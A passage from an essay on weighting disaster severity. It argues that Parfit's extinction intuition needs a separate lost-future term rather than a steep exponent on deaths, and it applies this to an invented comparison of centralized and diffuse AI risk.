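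A steeper slope can't express Parfit's view. With a world population of 8 billion, his first war kills 7.92 billion people and his second kills 1% more. Squaring the deaths makes the second war 2% worse than the first, and cubing them makes it 3% worse. For the second war to be ten times as bad as the first, the severity exponent would have to be about 229. An accident that kills two people would then be as bad as roughly 10^69 accidents that kill one.

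People who find Parfit's argument convincing therefore need a separate term for the lost future. One way to write the harm from a disaster is

N^b + q × L

Here q is the chance that humanity never recovers and L is the value of the lost future, measured in single deaths. q is practically zero for a train crash and 1 for extinction, and it could rise gradually in between, so that a disaster that killed 99% of people might have a q of 0.1. This avoids the jump at a severity floor and allows b to be chosen separately. Someone could set b at 1, treating ordinary accidents neutrally, and still consider extinction far worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Parfit's argument is thus no reason to use a steep line for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

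The separate term also has problems, the first of which is deciding how large L should be. About 130 million people are born each year. If humanity could otherwise expect to survive another 10,000 years at that rate, extinction would prevent 1.3 trillion births. An economist who discounts later lives by 3% a year would count them as about 4.3 billion, fewer than the people alive today. People who believe that nobody is harmed by never being born would set this part of L at zero, though they might still mourn the end of science, art and everything else people hoped to pass on.

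A large L also makes decisions depend on the least reliable numbers. In the invented comparison, diffuse AI caused 900 more expected deaths a year than centralized AI. With extinction counted as 1 trillion deaths, centralized AI loses that advantage if its yearly chance of causing extinction is higher by 1 in 1.1 billion. If diffuse AI's chance is higher, centralized AI's advantage grows. Nobody can measure differences that small, so someone who accepts a large L has to rely on arguments about races, theft and control to judge which arrangement is less likely to cause extinction, and there is no accident record to check those arguments against.
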